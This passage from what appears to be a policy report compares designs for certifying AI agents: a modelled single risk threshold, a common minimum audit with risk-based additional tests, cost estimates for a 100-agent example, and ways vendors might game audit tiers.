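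RTAU found that sustainability schemes also focus on publishing the important information in suitable detail, including how assessors work and what the results mean, rather than publishing everything. For the refund agent, one line about the $200 cap and the date of the last attempt to break it would probably help a buyer more than the full list of controls.

### A certification threshold in theory

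Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to study a single threshold for agents that operate a person's online account, for instance to shop on a website. If the website may block any agent, developers invest too little because the website can shut them out later. If users may bring any agent, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to others. Under a third arrangement, the website must admit an agent whose risk is below a certified limit and may block the rest.

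With the numbers that Zhang and Xu chose, total welfare is 9.86 under the best risk limit, compared with 8.78 when the website decides and 8.99 when the user does. But certification beats both alternatives only if the permitted risk is between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range they tested. A laxer limit leaves too much risk, and a stricter one makes compliance so expensive that developers may not seek certification.

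Because measurements contain errors, a certifier in the model who wants to be confident that an agent meets the limit has to demand a margin of safety. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005 and the certifier wants 95% confidence, the best limit of 0.0305 becomes an effective limit of about 0.022, at the edge of the useful range. A scheme with unreliable tests could lose nearly all the benefit of a well-chosen limit.

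The model also separates two meanings of "one bar" that are easy to confuse. An agent's risk is

*K* = *ρ*₀ ÷ (1 + *ρ*₁ × *i*)

where *ρ*₀ is the risk with no investment, *ρ*₁ is how well investment reduces it, and *i* is the developer's investment. With *ρ*₁ = 2, an agent that starts at 0.15 needs an investment of 1.96 to reach the limit of 0.0305. One that starts at 0.30 needs 4.42, and one that starts at 0.03 needs nothing. The limit on the remaining risk is uniform, but the work increases with the agent's original risk. A scheme could likewise hold every agent to the same maximum chance of serious harm and still ask far more of the search agent than of the opening-hours bot.

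The values in Zhang and Xu's model are illustrative, not estimates of any real market. They compare a single certification threshold only with having no certification, so we can't tell from their model whether several tiers would be better than one. A higher starting risk called for a stricter limit in 11 of their 14 variations, which gives some support to using different bars for different settings. They recommend lighter checks on tasks such as comparing products and stricter ones on payments, health care and legal submissions.

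### A common minimum with additions

A scheme can combine the two designs by giving every agent the same basic audit and adding tests for particular dangers. AIUC-1 does this to some extent, with some requirements for all agents and others that depend on capability. Sarbanes-Oxley audits combine them by requiring more evidence for controls that carry more risk.

The minimum has to cover the ways that the tests added for riskier agents could fail. If a vendor hides a tool, the scheme won't add the test for that tool, so the minimum has to include checks that would reveal it, and someone outside the vendor has to carry them out.

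| Minimum for every agent | Addition | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider checks the agent's live accounts, tools and data sources | Tests of access by role and between customers | The agent reads private data |
| A short hostile test through each channel open to outsiders | A longer test by attackers who adapt | The agent combines outside content, private data and the power to act |
| A record of tool calls and a tested way to stop the agent | Alarms on the value and number of actions | The agent moves money or changes important records |
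| A deadline for fixing each fault | An outside retest before the certificate continues | The fault could cause severe harm |

The deadline addresses the problem that many small companies report the same weakness year after year in their Sarbanes-Oxley self-assessments. AIUC wants the separate team that checks a financial institution's assessments to challenge the risk classification too. An agent scheme could apply the same rule to vendors.

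In the example with 100 agents, suppose this minimum costs $15,000 instead of $10,000, and a full audit still costs $60,000. With two high-risk agents misplaced, the scheme costs $1.86 million, which is $460,000 more than simple tiering. If the minimum shows that one of the two is high-risk and the assessor runs the remaining tests on that agent for $45,000, the extra cost rises to $505,000. The minimum then pays for itself if the full audit of that agent prevents about that much expected loss, even if the minimum finds nothing wrong with any other agent. The total is still less than a third of the cost of fully auditing every agent.

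Adding requirements individually, rather than by tier, also reduces what a vendor can gain by gaming the scheme. Under two tiers, a vendor that talks its way into the lower one saves $50,000. If that $50,000 is split across five separate tests, hiding one capability might save only $10,000, and the other four tests would still apply.

Adding random full audits would catch few misplaced agents in a small scheme. Five full audits among the 92 agents in the lower tier would cost about $225,000 on top of the minimum and have only an 11% chance of including either of the two misplaced ones. That money would be better spent on checking every agent's accounts and tools. Random audits would be more useful in a scheme with thousands of agents, where they could show how often agents are put in the wrong tier.

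The minimum can also change over time. A scheme may add another test for everyone after each incident, until a small vendor is paying for what amounts to a full audit. Vendors may meanwhile push to move tests out of the minimum or to raise the thresholds for the additions. The SEC's proposal, for example, would raise a threshold from $75 million to $2 billion for many companies. A scheme could make such changes easier to judge by publishing how many agents fall on each side of a threshold, how many faults assessors found there, and which tests the affected agents would no longer face.

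New vendors may ask for a lighter audit in their first years, like the one American law allows newly listed companies. A young company may need time to hire accountants, but an agent that can read every salary file is dangerous from its first day. The scheme could instead let a new vendor pay for the audit in instalments, or launch its agent with fewer tools and complete the remaining tests when it enables the others.
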